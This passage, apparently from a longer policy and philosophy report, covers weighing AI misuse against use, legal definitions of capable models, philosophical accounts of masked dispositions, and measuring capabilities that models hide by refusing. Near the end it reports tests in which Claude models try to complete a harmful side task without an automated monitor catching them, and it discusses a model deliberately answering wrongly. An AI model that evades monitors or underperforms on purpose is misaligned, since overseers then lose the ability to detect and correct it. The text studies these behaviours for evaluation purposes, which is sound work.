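The choice of baseline is the main difficulty. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each release raises the chance of a serious attack by 10 per cent over the level before it. Each developer can truthfully say that its release made little difference, but together the releases multiply the chance by about 2.6. A sensible response is to compare the risk after each release with the risk at a fixed date, as well as with the risk just before the release. This would show the total increase, though it would not settle which developer should have stopped.

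The baseline also depends on how permanent the alternatives are. A new open-weight model may add little when a closed model already does the same thing, but the closed model's owner can withdraw it or improve its filters. Developers should therefore be cautious about arguing that someone else's closed service makes their own open release harmless.

### Weighing misuse against use

Even a model with a high marginal risk may not be worth restricting if the restriction blocks too much good work. Anderljung and Hazell call this the *Misuse-Use Tradeoff*, and they propose estimating it by multiplying two ratios:

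Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)

Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on the misuses caught ÷ average effect on the uses caught)

If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than it costs in lost use. (Elsewhere in the paper they define the second ratio the other way up, but only the formula fits their claim that a high ratio is desirable.)

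Suppose a model gets one harmful request for every thousand legitimate ones, and the average misuse does 200 times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good. The value ratio is 0.2, so the model does five times as much good as harm. A filter that stops 90 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly stops 3 per cent of legitimate ones has a targetedness ratio of 30. The product of the two ratios is 6, which means the filter prevents six times as much harm as the good it blocks, so it is well worth having even though the model was beneficial without it.

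Now suppose that most of the attackers the filter stops switch to another model, so that stopping a misuse prevents only a tenth of its harm. The product falls to 0.6, and the filter does more harm than it prevents. Marginal risk therefore matters when valuing a safeguard as well as when deciding whether to release a model.

The formula is hard to apply because nobody knows these numbers. Developers can estimate how often a filter makes mistakes, but they can hardly estimate the average harm of a misuse, because one rare catastrophe might outweigh everything else. The formula can still help people find the assumption they disagree about. For instance, two people who agree about a filter's accuracy may find that they disagree only about whether attackers have an alternative. Anderljung and Hazell also argue that when the possible harm is very large in absolute terms, it is worth putting more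 resources into designing a precise restriction, even if the model's benefits are larger still.

Anderljung and Hazell also object to restricting capabilities in general, which they regard as a blunt tool. A developer often does not know who is asking or why. People who act after somebody has sent a fraudulent email or attacked a network know much more. Anderljung and Hazell therefore tend to prefer limiting the harm or punishing the offender. They cite an estimate that internet users would see 300 times as much spam if companies had not invested in stopping it.

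Forge comes close to the opposite conclusion. He thinks effective control benefits society more the earlier it comes in the development of knowledge, because a group that never obtains a technique cannot threaten anyone with it. Both arguments have some merit, and which matters more depends on the harm. Unlike early control, which affects everyone who would otherwise have the capability, later control can distinguish between them.

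Anderljung and Hazell argue that restricting capabilities makes sense when later measures are not enough, the harm is severe and a well-targeted restriction is available. They apply these criteria to fraudulent emails aimed at particular people, which a model can hardly distinguish from marketing. Blocking such text would interfere with ordinary business, so they favour monitoring for users who repeatedly produce it.

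Anderljung and Hazell give a different answer for toxic chemicals. In 2021 two researchers altered a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and within hours it had listed more than 40,000. Anderljung and Hazell would put such models behind an online service that blocks highly toxic results, with an approval process for researchers who need them. A determined group could still train its own model, but they think reducing the number of people who could cause harm is worthwhile. They add that measures outside AI, such as requiring chemical suppliers to screen orders, probably matter more.

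### How the law defines a capable model

A law on dangerous capabilities has to specify which models it covers, and it may or may not take safeguards into account. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), explicitly defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of applications. The model also had to perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be one that "could easily" be modified to do so. Examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make or use weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control.

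A model met this definition even if its developer supplied it with technical safeguards against misuse, such as refusal training or a filter. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so they would have had the same status.

The clause about modification also made the definition depend, in effect, on how hard it is to recover a removed capability. A model that had lost dangerous knowledge through unlearning could still have met the definition if a little fine-tuning restored that knowledge. A model that had never learned the subject would have had a stronger claim to exemption, but the order did not define "easily". NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, used the same definition for open-weight models, where the difficulty of recovery matters most.

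The definition had two other weaknesses. Its minimum size excluded small models, however dangerous their skills were. It also covered evading human control, which is a serious risk but has no obvious beneficial use that would make it dual use. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, relies less on particular dangers and defines a general-purpose model by its generality and its ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Providers of all such models have duties such as documentation. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider has further duties, including testing the model and reducing its risks. Whether a model poses systemic risk depends mainly on whether its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties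 began to apply in August 2025.

Computation is easier to check than capability, and refusals and filters cannot change how much computation the developer used. But the measure does not distinguish suppressing a capability from preventing it. If a developer left every virology text out of the training data, it would use about as much computation and its model would still cross the threshold. The developer could then ask the European Commission to treat the model as an exception. Conversely, a small model with unusual skill in biology could fall below the threshold, although the Commission can designate such a model itself.

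In the United States, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created the category "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models belong to it, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. It is also narrower than its predecessor, since a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify.

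The order does not set the threshold itself. Officials finalised the framework in August 2026, but CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that they had not released it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the range of models it covers as an unanswered question. De Mooy argues that the government could publish a threshold, as it does for encryption, while keeping its tests secret. In Semafor's *View*, Reed is less troubled by the secrecy. He thinks the framework is mainly useful for giving the government early warning of cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. But De Mooy's proposal would allow for that, since a developer could know that its model qualified without knowing how officials had tested it.

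The government also has stronger powers than those in the voluntary framework. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. De Mooy says the government used an export-control order and that Anthropic's frontier models were unavailable for 19 days.

Unlike Biden's order, the 2026 order does not mention safeguards in connection with what makes a model "covered". If officials tested Fable 5.1 with its classifiers running, they might conclude that it fell below the threshold, but with the classifiers off they would get the same result as for Mythos 5.1.

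## What a capacity is and what can block it

A fragile glass packed in foam can fall to the floor without breaking. Most people would still call it fragile, because the foam protects the glass without changing it. Philosophers call properties like fragility *dispositions*, and they discuss capacities, powers and abilities in much the same way. They disagree about what it takes to have a disposition, and about whether something that blocks a disposition can be part of the object that has it.

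### Capacities and regularities

In her 1989 book *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued that the basic causal claims of science ascribe capacities to things rather than report regularities. The claim that aspirin relieves headaches means that aspirin, because it is aspirin, has the capacity to relieve them, even if it doesn't always do so. *Remarks on Chapter 3 of Cartwright's Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* explains that a cause keeps its capacity in every situation, although other factors sometimes override it. For Cartwright, one headache that aspirin cured is enough to show that aspirin has this capacity, since it could not have cured the headache without it.

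A capacity can be stable even if its effect rarely appears, because several causes usually act at once. Cartwright (2007), in *What makes a capacity a disposition?*, interprets the law of gravity to mean that an object of mass M has a capacity of strength GMm/r² to attract an object of mass m at a distance r, where G is a constant. A shelf stops a book from falling, but the Earth pulls on the book just as hard as it would without the shelf.

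A single cause can also have two capacities that work against each other. In an example Cartwright discusses, contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis (a blood clot in a vessel) through a chemical that forms in the body, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can itself cause thrombosis. Suppose that half of 10,000 women who do not take the pill become pregnant, and ten of them develop thrombosis as a result. Another 10,000 women take the pill and none becomes pregnant, but the chemical gives ten of them thrombosis. The two groups would show no association between the pill and thrombosis, although the pill caused ten cases and prevented about ten others. To detect the pill's capacity to cause thrombosis, a researcher could compare women who take it with women who don't, among those who would not have become pregnant anyway.

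Empiricists, who base knowledge of the world on observation, object that nobody observes a capacity. People observe how often one kind of event follows another. They summarise these frequencies as probabilities, the probabilities as causal laws, and the causal laws as capacities. On this view, a claim about a capacity adds nothing to the observed frequencies. It is only an "inference ticket", which lets someone move from one fact about probabilities to another.

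Cartwright replies that nobody can write the summary without already using the idea of a capacity. In the thrombosis example, the researcher has to know which other causes were present and also whether they acted, in particular whether the pill prevented a pregnancy that would otherwise have happened. Interactions raise a similar problem. An acid and a base neutralise each other, so any generalisation about what acids do needs an exception for such cases. Cartwright thinks there is no general way to pick out the exceptions without mentioning capacities.

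She also denies that regularities are a better place to start. Stable regularities are uncommon outside astronomy and the laboratory, where few causes interfere. In an interview with The Philosophers' Magazine, she gives the example of a pin stuck between floorboards. Someone who uses a magnet to get it out has no exact law for that pin in that floor and relies on the much cruder claim that magnets attract pins.

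This is a strong reply to the view that capacities are shorthand for probabilities, but it is less clear that it shows capacities are fundamental. An empiricist could accept that scientists need causal concepts and still doubt that this shows what the world is ultimately made of.

### The simple conditional analysis

Another way to make dispositions less mysterious is to define them by what would happen in certain circumstances. According to the simple conditional analysis:

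An object is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M if C.

Here M is the response, such as breaking, and C is the circumstance that triggers it, such as a hard knock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) names Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among the philosophers who endorsed this analysis. The analysis explains how a glass can be fragile for years without breaking, since its fragility depends only on what it would do if someone knocked it. But there are three kinds of counterexample to the analysis.

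C. B. Martin published the first kind in 1994. Suppose a wire is "live" if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. A dead wire is attached to an "electro-fink", a device that senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live. The wire would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, so by the simple analysis it is already live, which is wrong. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire go dead whenever a conductor touches it. Before contact, that wire is live, but it would not conduct electricity if a conductor touched it. A *fink* adds or removes a disposition in exactly the circumstances that would test it.

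Critics have questioned the timing in this example. If the device reacts after the conductor touches the wire, some current should flow first, and if it reacts at the same instant, the example seems physically impossible. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, answers that many effects take time. If the effect in question is enough current to electrocute someone, a fast device can cut the current off before that much has flowed, as a circuit breaker does.

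Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird described *masks*, which Bird calls antidotes. A mask stops a disposition from showing without taking it away. Examples are foam packed around a glass and an antidote swallowed with arsenic. Unlike a fink, the foam never changes how fragile the glass is. The simple analysis again gives the wrong answer, because the packed glass is fragile but would not break if dropped.

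A *mimicker* produces the response without the disposition. In an example from Lewis, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when someone strikes it. A man who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart. So the dish would end up broken if someone struck it, though it isn't fragile.

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by redescribing the cases. They think the packed glass has a more complicated disposition, to break when someone strikes it *and there is no packing*, rather than a disposition to break when someone strikes it. The analysis gives the right answer for both dispositions. But a glass would then lose a disposition when someone packed it and regain it when someone unpacked it, with no change to the glass itself.

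Lewis rejects this because he thinks dispositions are *intrinsic*, meaning they depend only on the object itself and the laws of nature. He imagines Willie, a weak pacifist with a very big brother who is strong and willing to fight. Anyone who bothers Willie will get hurt, but the disposition to hurt them belongs to the brother.

Some dispositions seem to depend on an object's surroundings. Handfield's *Unfinkable dispositions* mentions vulnerability, which can differ between two identical people if only one has outside protection. Fragility fits Lewis's view better, because people ordinarily call a glass fragile whether or not it is in its box.

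### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis tries to repair the conditional analysis by adding the property that does the causal work. Slightly simplified, his version is:

An object is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if and only if it has an intrinsic property that, together with the stimulus, would cause that response if the stimulus occurred and the object kept the property for long enough.

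For a glass, B is whatever feature of its structure makes it break. In the full version, B must also include everything inside the object that the effect requires. Otherwise, a sturdy glass with only half of what it needed to be fragile would already count as fragile if it would gain the other half on impact.

This analysis gives the right answer for finks. A live wire attached to the reversed device has an internal property that makes it live. The device would remove that property, but the analysis is about what would happen if the wire kept it. In that case the wire would conduct, so it counts as live. A dead wire attached to the original device does not yet have such a property, so it counts as dead.

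Lewis's analysis does not handle masks. Supposing that the glass keeps its brittle structure throughout the fall changes nothing, because a packed glass keeps it anyway. The foam absorbs the blow and the glass doesn't break, so the analysis still wrongly implies that the packed glass is not disposed to break.

Lewis replies that the description of the trigger needs correcting, not the analysis. A poison, for example, is a substance that kills people who swallow it *without its antidote*. One could likewise define a fragile glass as one that would break if someone struck it with no packing around it. Lewis suspects that choosing between talking of masks and correcting the description makes no substantive difference.

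The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reply conflicts with his claim that dispositions are intrinsic. If the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, it differs in disposition from an exact duplicate outside the box, which clearly is disposed to break.

Turyn's *On dispositional masks* raises two further objections. First, infinitely many things could mask a disposition, so no list of exclusions would be complete. Second, even a completely specific description might not determine what happens, because the laws of nature may involve chance. Two identical glasses could fall in identical conditions and only one might break.

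Turyn also notes that a mask can be partial. A lid on a cup of tea keeps in most of the heat. Bubble wrap might cut the chance that a dropped glass breaks from 100 per cent to 10 per cent. If the glass breaks anyway, Turyn would still call the wrap a mask, because otherwise nobody could know whether a glass was masked until someone dropped it.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman replace the single conditional with a proportion. For them, an object is disposed to M when C if it would M in a suitable proportion of the possible situations in which C happens. A glass packed in foam still counts as fragile because foam is present in only some of the situations in which people drop glasses. Their account also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another, which a yes-or-no conditional cannot do. But there are infinitely many possible situations, and nobody has a clear way to measure a proportion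 of them. What counts as "suitable" also varies with the speaker's purposes.

### Can a mask be part of the object?

Foam is separate from the glass it protects, so it is easy to say that the glass is still fragile. Choi thinks that if an object's own make-up would prevent it from breaking, the object isn't disposed to break. Randolph Clarke and Simon Kittle disagree, and think that a fink or a mask can be internal to the object.

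Handfield supports Choi with a variation on an example from Lewis. In Lewis's story, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass, ready to cast a spell that will toughen it if anyone strikes it. The glass is still fragile, because it is just like every other glass from the same production line. In Handfield's story, the sorcerer has enchanted the glass in advance, so that it will turn itself rubbery as soon as someone strikes it. Handfield thinks this glass has an odd form of non-fragility.

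Choi suggests that people use two tests to decide such cases. They ask whether the object would break if someone struck it, and whether it could have an exact duplicate, under the same laws of nature, that was clearly fragile. The glass with the watchful sorcerer passes the second test, because an unguarded duplicate is clearly fragile. The enchanted glass fails both, because it wouldn't break if struck and every duplicate of it is enchanted too.

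Ashwell cites Clarke's argument that the tests contradict each other when something outside an object has disabled its internal fink. Suppose two enchanted glasses are exactly alike inside, but a rival sorcerer stands ready to block the enchantment on one of them. That glass would break if struck, and the other would not. In *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010), Ashwell argues that anyone who accepts finks and masks at all should accept internal ones.

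Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, describes two of Clarke's own examples, which are about people. In one, a strong man has a condition that saps his strength whenever he touches something heavy. In the other, Clarke remembers a childhood game of American football in which he broke free of the defenders, ran for the goal and dropped the ball. Clarke thinks he was able to score, but that his tendency to drop the ball while running masked this ability.

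Choi answers that the same reasoning leads to absurd results. Aluminium has the kind of structure that makes other metals rust, but a layer of oxide forms on it and prevents rusting. A healthy bird is heavy enough to fall, but its ability to fly keeps it in the air. If the strong man is still strong, Choi argues, then aluminium is disposed to rust and healthy birds are disposed to fall out of the sky. Clarke denies that the cases are alike, but Choi wants a principle that separates them.

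Kittle thinks a phrase like "disposed to fall" doesn't identify a disposition until someone specifies the circumstances. A bird is disposed to fall in a vacuum, for instance, and probably also at a height of 10 to 20 kilometres. He adds that dispositions vary in how reliably the response must follow. If a bird must fly in 90 per cent of ordinary situations to count as disposed to fly, then it falls in at most 10 per cent of them, too few to count as disposed to fall as well. But scoring in football is difficult, so a boy might count as disposed to score if he succeeds on 30 per cent of his runs, and as disposed to drop the ball if he drops it on 20 per cent. The boy can have both dispositions, and on some runs one will mask the other.

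This separates the cases fairly well, although the percentages are only illustrations and Kittle does not explain how to set them. Turyn, whose theory is neutral on internal masks, thinks the football example is better described as a disposition to score some of the time. He suggests drunkenness as a more convincing example of an internal interferer, because it is a state of the drinker's own body that interferes with capacities such as walking in a straight line.

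Suppose a manufacturer permanently seals a sheet of brittle glass inside tough plastic and sells it as one product. Choi must say that the product isn't fragile, but he can still say that the glass is, because the plastic is outside the glass. Turyn likewise distinguishes a wrapped glass, whose fragility the wrapping masks, from the larger object made up of the glass and its wrapping, which has no fragility to mask.

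Someone on Clarke's side can say that the product is fragile because it contains the structure that makes ordinary glass fragile, and that the plastic masks this fragility. But they must then explain why having the right structure is enough here but not for aluminium. Kittle would first ask which circumstances the speaker has in mind. In an example he borrows, a factory worker packs vases in foam and a vandal tries to smash them without unwrapping them. The worker says the vases are disposed to break and the vandal says they aren't, and both are right because the worker means without the foam and the vandal means with it. By the same reasoning, the sealed product is not disposed to break in an ordinary fall, but may well be disposed to break if someone first strips off the plastic.

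They can all agree that the product would survive a fall now but not without the plastic. Clarke thinks stripping off the plastic exposes a fragility that was there all along, while Choi thinks the product becomes fragile at that moment. Choi's answer can seem strange, because removing the plastic adds nothing to the glass that could make it fragile. Handfield replies that an object's dispositions depend on its whole internal state, so taking a part away can change them as much as adding one.

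Distinguishing the part from the whole resolves most of the disagreement about the sealed product. It helps much less when the protection runs throughout the object, as in the enchanted glass, because there is no separate fragile part.

### General and specific abilities

Abilities are powers of people and other agents to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes two kinds with the example of a trained tennis player. When she stands at the service line with a racket and a ball, she has the *specific ability* to serve, because nothing prevents her from serving. When she is miles from any court and has no racket, she still has the *general ability*, which a person who never learned to serve lacks. J. L. Austin noticed a related ambiguity in "can", which may mean that a person has the ability, the opportunity, or both.

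General abilities also differ in how wide a range of conditions they cover. Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, imagines four people who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only while listening to music. Marvin needs one particular song, Mary needs heavy metal, Marty needs classical music, and Margot needs music of any kind. All four have the general ability even when no music is playing, but an examiner who tested them in a quiet room would conclude that none of them had it.

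The natural conditional analysis of ability, which parallels the one for fragility, fails in both directions. It holds that a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. A good golfer who misses an easy putt did try, and she still had the ability to make it. Keith Lehrer imagined the opposite case, a man with a pathological aversion to small red sweets. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose it, so he seems unable to take one.

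Michael Fara analyses ability as a disposition. In his view, a person has the ability to do something in certain circumstances if she is disposed to do it when she tries to in those circumstances. Abilities can then be masked, as fragility can. A pianist whose hands are tied would fail if she tried to play, but she still has the ability, which the rope masks. A drunk pianist may be a similar case, with the mask inside her body.

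Clarke objects that this leaves out part of what people ordinarily mean by ability. If the pianist did not tie the rope and can't undo it, then whether she plays is not up to her, and we would naturally say she is unable to play. Fara's defenders can answer that she lacks only the specific ability and keeps the general one.

Lehrer's man is harder to classify, because his aversion stops him from even trying to take the sweet, rather than interfering with his hand once he reaches for it. Fara believes his own analysis can handle such cases, but Clarke doubts it. One could say that the man has the general ability to pick up small objects, including red ones, and that the aversion blocks its use, or that being able to try is part of being able to act, so he lacks the ability until the aversion goes. The first description is better for predicting what he would do after a cure, and the second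 for predicting what he will do while he still has the aversion.

Someone can also know how to do something without being able to do it. A retired ski instructor who can no longer physically ski may still know how it is done and be able to teach others. Some philosophers say she has kept her knowledge and lost her ability. Others say she is still able to ski in one sense, because she would succeed in suitable circumstances, such as if she had a healthy body.

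### Having an ability and being able to acquire one

A pianist whose hands are tied cannot play at the moment, but unlike someone who has never had a lesson, she already knows how. Aristotle drew this distinction in *On the Soul*, using knowledge of grammar as his example. Someone who has not studied grammar is a potential knower of it because humans can learn, but he has to change by learning before he can use it. Someone who has studied it is a potential knower in another sense, because he can use his knowledge whenever he likes if nothing prevents him. A third person is actually using that knowledge when he recognises a particular letter.

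Barbara Vetter has a more general account. She thinks dispositions are closer to what a thing *can* do than to what it would do if something triggered it. She calls a potentiality to acquire a further potentiality an *iterated potentiality*. The beginner has a potentiality to acquire the ability to play the piano, and that ability is itself a potentiality to play. The chain is longer for a newborn baby, who must first develop the coordination that would let her learn.

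Iterated potentialities are so common that we learn little about what a thing can do as it is from knowing that it has one. In Sydney Shoemaker's example of a *conditional power*, a piece of butter shaped like a knife would cut wood if it became steel, but nobody would call it a wood-cutting tool whose power is masked. To give it that power, someone would have to replace almost everything about it except its shape.

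In extreme cases, unblocking an ability is clearly different from acquiring one. Untying the pianist's hands lets her use a skill she already has, while lessons give a beginner a new one. But a pianist who has not played for thirty years could fall anywhere between these cases. If she plays well again after an afternoon of practice, most of her ability probably survived. If she needs as many lessons as someone who has never played, she had lost the ability and kept only the potentiality to learn, which a beginner also has.

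## When a model has a capability it does not show

If a language model declines to look for a flaw in a program, a tester doesn't learn whether it could have found one. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis of human ability to this problem. Roughly, they think a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Much of their paper explains what "trying" could mean for a system that may have no intentions.

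They start from how people test abilities. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. The evaluator hands him some vases and compares his verdicts with the known answers. The choice of vases and the marking scheme determine what "telling them apart" means in this test. The lighting and the time Kevin gets with each vase are *background conditions*. For a language model, these include the wording of the prompt and the method of picking each token from the model's scores.

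### Three requirements

Harding and Sharadin think an account of capabilities should meet three requirements, the first of which is reliability. A person might identify one forgery by luck, and a program that picked every token at random would occasionally produce a correct proof, but nobody would say it can do mathematics. How reliable a model must be depends on the capability. People may worry, for example, if a model produces hate speech in any situation at all.

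The second requirement is to distinguish competence from performance, because a model can have a capability it doesn't show. A model often does better on the same questions when the prompt includes worked examples or when the model writes out its reasoning first, even though its weights haven't changed.

The third is non-coincidence, which rules out success for the wrong reason. Kevin might have memorised which vases are forgeries, or he might be sorting them by how worn they look. BERT, an early language model, similarly scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another by relying largely on shortcuts, such as answering yes when the sentences shared enough words. It did worse on questions that researchers had designed so that the shortcuts would fail.

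On the analysis Harding and Sharadin call "orthodox", a model can do X if it reliably does X under some background conditions. They think most people in machine learning assume something like this. The analysis meets the first two requirements but not the third. For example, a user could tell a model to answer 57 to every question and then ask for the sum of 23 and 34. The model would give the right answer without adding the numbers. A tester free to choose any background conditions could put the answer in every prompt.

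### The conditional analysis of model abilities

Harding and Sharadin's own definition adds a conditional:

A model is able to do X if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X on the test questions where the best explanation of its output is that the model is directed at doing X.

They use "trying" as shorthand for the "if" part, without claiming that models have intentions, and propose a behavioural test for it. An output is directed at X if it changes when the tester changes something relevant to X and stays the same when the tester changes something irrelevant. A model that is adding 23 and 34 should give a different answer when 23 becomes 24, but the same answer when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The model that was told to output 57 fails the first part. A model can pass both parts with wrong answers, so it can try and fail.

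To apply the definition, an evaluator discards the outputs that were not attempts at the task and counts the successes among the rest. The evaluator repeats this under other background conditions, and the model has the capability if it reliably succeeds under any one set of them. Evaluators can therefore use different prompts for different models and still compare them fairly. Putting the answer in the prompt does not demonstrate the capability, because a model that repeats the answer is not attempting the task.

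The behavioural test may not work for some tasks, such as translation, where almost any change to a sentence matters and there may be no irrelevant change to try. A model that can answer correctly but deliberately answers wrongly is a harder case, which Harding and Sharadin do not discuss. Its answer could change when the question changes and stay the same when the question is merely reworded, so the evaluator would wrongly record that the model tried and failed. The full definition could avoid this mistake, because trying to answer correctly isn't the best explanation of the model's output. But the evaluator would have to discover that, perhaps by examining the model's internal workings, as Harding and Sharadin recommend when behavioural evidence is inconclusive.

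### A model that refuses

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions about flaws in programs. It refuses 90, answers ten and gets nine right, so its raw score is 9 per cent. But the refusals would be much the same whichever program the question contained, so under the test for trying they don't count as attempts. The evaluator discards them, which leaves nine successes in ten attempts. This is some evidence of the capability, though the model may have answered only the easy questions. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when the attempts cover a narrow range.

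Definitions based on observed performance handle refusal less well. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test questions. A model that always refuses fails such questions consistently, so under this definition it would seem to lack the capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) also requires good average performance across questions and prompts, but it distinguishes absent capabilities, which a model needs training to acquire, from *latent* ones. Prompting or "steering" (adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs) can bring out a latent capability. A capability that a model usually refuses to use would often count as latent.

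Harding and Sharadin think reinforcement learning from human feedback mostly changes how often a model tries to do harmful things, and has little effect on how often it succeeds when it tries. They point out that this training changes the weights little compared with earlier training, and that common versions of it penalise large departures from the original model's outputs. Further training also easily undoes its effects. They recommend reporting how often a model tries as well as what it can do.

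A score that mixes a model's willingness with its ability is hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026) tested whether its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 could carry out a harmful side task during an assigned job without an automated monitor catching it. When the monitor could not read the model's reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6 per cent of the time, against 49 per cent for the larger Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic explains that Haiku 5.5 often declined to try, and that the monitor caught most of its attempts. The 6 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how well Haiku 5.5 would do if it always tried.

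Refusal training that worked perfectly would raise a deeper problem, because the model would never try, whatever the prompt. Harding and Sharadin think we would then want to say that training had removed its ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They recognise this as the problem in Lehrer's example of a man who cannot bring himself to choose a red sweet.

The conditional has to be about what would happen if the model tried, which a record of refusals cannot establish. If it were only about the outputs a model actually produces, a model that never tried would satisfy it trivially, even if it knew nothing about the subject.

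Harding and Sharadin suggest a possible repair, taken from work by Mandelkern and colleagues on human ability. On this account, a model is able to do X if some action is practically available to it and it would typically do X by trying that action. They measure availability by the probability the model gives to outputs that count as the action. A model that refuses 99 times in 100 still gives an attempt some probability, while a model that always refuses gives it practically none and so lacks the ability. This matches intuition, but it makes ability a matter of degree, and someone would still have to decide how probable an attempt must be to count as available.

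### Where the model ends

Whether a refusing system has a capability also depends on what counts as "the model". Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and parameters, which together determine the score it gives each possible next token. They treat everything else, including the developer's standing instructions and any filters, as background conditions. They regard this as a convention and defend it on the ground that evaluators vary the background conditions while keeping the parameters the same. If evaluators never varied some feature, it would make sense to count it as part of the model.

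One of Claude Fable 5's safeguards is hard to classify as inside or outside the model. Anthropic screens all traffic for harmful cyber use with a probe that reads the model's internal activity, and sends suspicious traffic to a separate classifier model. Although the probe relies on that internal activity, Anthropic could switch it off without changing any of the weights, so it is outside the model by Harding and Sharadin's convention. A customer who only uses Fable 5 with its filters could reasonably count the whole product as the model, including Opus 4.8, which answers many of the requests that the filters block.

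Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect filter that stops every output of some harmful kind. The model and filter together cannot produce such outputs. The model by itself keeps its *generic* ability to produce them and lacks only the *deployment-specific* one, because the filter masks the ability in that setting. Anyone who accepts that abilities can be masked should agree, since the filter is as separate from the model as packing foam is from the glass it protects.

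Trained refusal is part of the model's parameters, so it lies inside the boundary. Harding and Sharadin do not call it a mask, and applying the philosophers' dispute about internal masks to it goes beyond their claims. The dispute hardly matters for most real models, because a model may refuse one wording of a request and answer another with the same weights. For Harding and Sharadin, a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds in some conditions.

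The dispute does matter for a model whose weights would make it refuse under all conditions. Clarke could say the model has the capability and its refusal training masks it, because whatever would produce the answer is still in the network. Choi would presumably deny this, because neither the model nor an exact copy, which would have the same refusal training, would answer if asked. If someone then trained the model to stop refusing, Clarke could say the training revealed a capability the model already had, while Choi would say the model had just gained it.

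By Harding and Sharadin's convention, fine-tuning produces a different model because it changes the parameters. On their view, a tester who fine-tunes away the refusals is studying a second model and drawing conclusions about the first.

Clarke's description seems more useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights, since it focuses on what someone could recover from them. Choi's fits a customer with only an online account, for whom a model that always refuses is no more useful than one that doesn't know the answer. Neither description establishes how hard it would be to recover the capability.

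### Revealing a capability or creating one

Fine-tuning can show what a model can already do, but it may also teach the model something new. The same problem arises when testing a dead wire connected to an electro-fink, a device that makes the wire live when a conductor touches it. Anyone who tested the wire with a conductor would wrongly conclude that it had been live all along.

Harding and Sharadin suggest looking at how much computation the fine-tuning took. If it took very little compared with the original training, success is indirect evidence that the model already had the ability. Two checks that they do not propose would make this inference safer. Researchers could check whether the fine-tuning examples contained the test answers, and they could compare the model with one that never learned the subject, as they do for unlearned models.

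Suppose a model refuses to translate Latin. A tester fine-tunes it on 50 translated sentences, and it then translates a thousand others with many words that were not in the 50. The model must have learned most of its Latin before the fine-tuning, because 50 sentences could not have taught it those words. If it could translate only sentences very similar to the 50, the fine-tuning might have taught it all the Latin it could translate. The tester then trains a comparison model, which had no Latin in its earlier training data, on the same 50 sentences. If that model cannot translate the thousand others, the 50 sentences alone do not explain the first model's success.

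The comparison model should match the first in size and in all its training data except the Latin. Otherwise, learning quickly may show only that the first model was better prepared to learn. For example, a model trained on plenty of Italian and Spanish would probably learn Latin faster than one trained only on Chinese, even if neither could translate Latin at the start. For the largest models, a match this close would require paying for a second pretraining run, so testers will usually have to accept a rougher one.

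Many results will fall between the extremes. If the first model needed 5,000 sentences to reach a given standard and the comparison model needed 50,000, the first had probably kept some useful knowledge, perhaps the grammar but not much vocabulary. Reporting both numbers would be more informative than arguing about whether the fine-tuning revealed the capability or created it.

Another approach is to measure how often the model succeeded before training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which is about reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, separates tasks on which a model has practically no chance of success from those it can solve reliably. Moving a task from the first group to the second would look more like adding a skill than raising its success rate from 40 to 90 per cent would. But this measure is misleading unless the tester has dealt with refusals first, because a model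 that always refuses to translate Latin has a success rate of zero however much Latin it knows.

Fine-tuning can also fail to bring out a capability the model has. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a similar test with a monitor and a harmful side task. When the monitor could read its reasoning, the model almost never succeeded. An automated search for a better prompt raised its success rate to 9.2 per cent, while fine-tuning on successful examples helped less. When the monitor could not see its reasoning, the model succeeded 14.4 per cent of the time. Anthropic concluded that the original result had underestimated the capability. Fine-tuning alone would also have led to an underestimate, partly because it made the model decline the side task more often.

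### Testing with safeguards off

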